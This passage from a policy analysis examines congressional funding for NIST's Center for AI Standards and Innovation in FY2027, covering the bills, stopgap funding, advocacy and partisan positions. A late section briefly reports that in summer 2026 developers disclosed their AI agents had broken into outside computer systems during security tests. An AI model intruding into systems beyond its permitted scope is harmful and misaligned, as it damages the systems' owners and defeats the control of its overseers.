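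Much of the restored money, $175 million, is for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which the administration wanted to close. The program supports a national network of centers that advise small manufacturers, so many members of Congress have a center or its customers in their state or district. The committee cited support from both parties and both chambers.

The program also has a founding law, but that alone does not explain its success, because the Minority Business Development Agency has one too and the House committee still cut that agency's budget from $50 million to $13.5 million. In this bill, a local constituency seems to have mattered more than a statute, and CAISI has neither.

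### The Senate draft and the stopgap

The Senate moved much later. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its bill on November 12, more than a month after the fiscal year had begun. *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) is still a draft for the committee's use. It is dated June, with the day left blank, which suggests that senators had hoped to finish it before the summer. There is no sign that the committee has voted on it.

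The draft provides $1.1 billion for NIST, about $200 million less than the House bill. The Senate Republicans' summary gives no figure for CAISI, but mentions AI as one of several research fields that NIST and the NSF should support.

Agencies are operating under the continuing resolution that lasts until December 11. *Congress Punts Government Funding Fight Until After the Midterms* (Kalra, 2026) reports that Congress postponed the larger decisions until after the November elections, whose outcome was likely to shape any broader budget deal. The administration has reportedly suggested another resolution until March 31, while some Democrats want one that ends in February, according to Trapnell. Either date would leave the decision to the new Congress, which takes office on January 3, 2027.

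A continuing resolution delays a requested increase without rejecting it. At last year's rate, CAISI would have about $5 million for the six months to March 31, compared with about $13.5 million under the full request. If Congress then approved the full $27 million, the center would have about $22 million for the remaining six months. CAISI could keep what it did not spend, because NIST's research money does not expire, but managers can't safely offer 34 new jobs before they know whether the money will come.

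Continuing resolutions also usually forbid new activities. The House committee's grants for chip security would probably have to wait for a regular appropriation.

Another year at the FY2026 rate might be better for NIST as a whole than either the House bill or the president's request, because both would cut NIST's own research. But CAISI would then get none of its proposed increase. The Biden administration's much larger AI request was lost the same way in FY2025.

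Congress could avoid the delay by writing an exception for CAISI into the next resolution. The White House has sent Congress a list of exceptions it wants. Trapnell's account of the list includes defense, the Golden Dome missile shield and wildfire suppression, but not CAISI.

### The case for a larger budget

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations made the broadest public appeal for FY2027 funding in an April 21, 2026, letter to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee. The signers included the University of California, Berkeley; the software company Workday; the centrist think tank Third Way; and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI risks.

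The signers argued that NIST's skill in measurement and its reputation for impartiality made it the right agency to test AI. They wrote that its work measuring the abilities and risks of AI systems would build public trust, which would encourage innovation while protecting the public from harm. They also presented the money as a way to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan. They described risks only in general terms, without mentioning cyberattacks or biological weapons, perhaps because the Republican committee they were addressing was more interested in competition with China.

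Some of the signers could benefit directly from a larger NIST budget. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, won $6 million from the agency in 2024 for an AI research center. Their arguments may still be right, but counting the signers overstates how much disinterested support the letter shows.

It is also hard to tell whether the letter had any effect. Nine days later, the subcommittee approved its bill, which increased CAISI's funding, but the administration had already requested a larger increase. The signers did not ask for a specific sum, so it's impossible to judge from the final figure whether they succeeded.

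None of the leading model developers signed. OpenAI had separately asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support by August, ABC News reported. A developer might want a respected federal test to reassure customers, and might prefer one capable national tester to different requirements in each state. After the export controls of June 2026, companies also had reason to want government reviewers who could work quickly.

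#### Industry influence

OpenAI's support gives the industry's critics a reason for suspicion, because companies rarely ask for more funding for inspectors they fear. The same report contrasts CAISI with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISI depends on developers for early access to their models and cannot demand changes.

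With a larger public budget, CAISI could rent its own computers and hire more experts, so it would rely less on help from the companies it tests. But it would still need their permission to test unreleased models. If its evaluations remained unpublished, as they have since the summer, more money could give developers a free private testing service. Critics of industry influence therefore have a stronger case for making publication a condition of the funding than for opposing the funding.

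#### The administration's mixed position

The Trump administration wants to raise CAISI's budget while cutting NIST's by 54%. Administration officials seem to think that the center is useful for national security and competition, and that the government can do without much of NIST's other work.

This makes a coalition harder to form. Democrats who want to protect NIST may distrust a request that gives one center more money while cutting its parent agency. House Democrats attacked the Republican bill's cuts to scientific research and voted against it, although it would have raised CAISI's ceiling. Republicans who want a smaller NIST may accept the administration's cuts more readily than its one increase.

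White House officials cannot easily make up the difference. Michael Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy, to which some CAISI officials now reportedly answer, has a budget of only $8.0 million, less than CAISI's. The administration requested the same amount for the office for FY2027.

### How the parties changed their positions

Republicans were suspicious of federal AI safety work in 2023 and 2024, but they objected mainly to Biden's order. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Many Republicans considered this an abuse of emergency powers. The party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

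Most of CAISI's early work came from that order, so the center attracted some of the same suspicion. But it always had Republican supporters. The House had a Republican majority when Congress approved the center's first $10 million in March 2024. Senator Todd Young had helped request the money, and Representatives Frank Lucas and Jay Obernolte backed the bill to write the center into law.

#### The December 2023 letter

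Members of both parties sharply criticized the center's methods early on. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee, including Lucas and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST's director about the new institute's plans to fund outside research. They complained that NIST had not explained how it would choose the recipients. They also doubted the quality of much AI safety research, which they said often relied on its own earlier claims and lacked criticism from outside experts. They wrote that NIST should hold this research to the same standards as other science.

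News reports at the time named the RAND Corporation, a think tank, as a likely recipient. RAND had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that prioritized catastrophic risks from AI. Some critics feared that a small group of like-minded donors and researchers would shape the government's idea of safety. They were also objecting to outside influence, but from philanthropists instead of technology companies.

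The lawmakers' concerns about the science had merit. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities in AI models, and a model's score can change greatly with the tools and time testers give it. But much of the lawmakers' complaint was about open competition and outside review, which NIST could provide. They did not demand in the letter that the institute close. Lucas supported the founding bill nine months later, and Lofgren defended NIST's budget.

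CAISI has since answered some of these doubts by publishing its methods and results, including its tests of AI agents. The halt in publication weakens that answer, because outside experts cannot criticize evaluations they haven't seen.

#### Charges of political slant

After Trump returned to office, some officials accused NIST itself of political bias. In its FY2026 budget request, the administration proposed to cut NIST by $325 million and claimed that the agency's awards had advanced "a radical climate agenda", according to MeriTalk. A Republican-led House subcommittee nonetheless proposed to raise NIST's budget by nearly $123 million. The final agreement also rejected the cut, as the Senate Appropriations Committee emphasized in its summary.

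In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center's mission now emphasized security and competition with China.

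The change made the center easier for Republicans to support, but it did not remove politics from its work. Critics already fear White House influence on the center's findings, and a Democratic administration might remove the FY2027 request's language about free speech and American values. Publishing test methods in advance would help limit bias from either party, because officials would find it harder to change the standard after seeing the result.

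#### Support in 2026

By 2026, leading members of both parties wanted a stronger CAISI. Obernolte's founding bill cleared the House Science Committee in June with bipartisan support, Roll Call reported.

The center's new name, its security mission and competition with China probably explain more of the change in Republican support for CAISI's budget than Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking ability alarmed officials after its announcement in April. Republican support had begun earlier. Congress restored the center's $10 million ceiling in January, and NIST must have prepared most of its FY2027 request before the announcement. Mythos did clearly influence the June order.

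Mythos also strengthened one argument against CAISI. If the main danger is hacking, an appropriator can reasonably ask why the Commerce Department should test for it when the National Security Agency (NSA) has far more money and expertise. The June order gave the NSA a leading role in that testing.

The overlap is larger for cyber tests than for CAISI's other work, such as its tests for biological and chemical risks. CAISI can publish unclassified findings that companies and researchers can use. Some developers may also be more willing to share an unreleased model with a standards agency than with an intelligence agency. Congress could reduce the duplication by stating which agency leads on each risk, but neither the order nor the House committee's CAISI instructions do so.

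### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. The reports increased public anxiety about AI, and Britain increased funding for its own institute that October. There is no comparable evidence that the reports affected votes or funding for CAISI.

The House Appropriations Committee voted in May and the House Science Committee in June, before most of the disclosures. The September continuing resolution kept agencies at roughly their existing funding. The Senate's bill text came afterward, but it provides less for NIST than the House bill. The opening pages of the Senate committee's explanatory statement mention AI only in a list of research fields, though they discuss crime, the census and the Moon at some length. Even a generous Senate figure for CAISI would be hard to attribute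 to the incidents, because the administration had already requested more money in April.

President Trump responded with a voluntary agreement with AI companies and a new White House body, neither of which needed Congress to approve a larger budget for CAISI. Members of Congress have asked about the center's unpublished reports, but neither chamber has yet voted on a regular FY2027 spending bill for it. The timing of the elections may partly explain the delay.

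The final FY2027 act will be a better test. If Congress gives CAISI more than the $27 million the administration requested before the summer, the incidents will be a likely reason.
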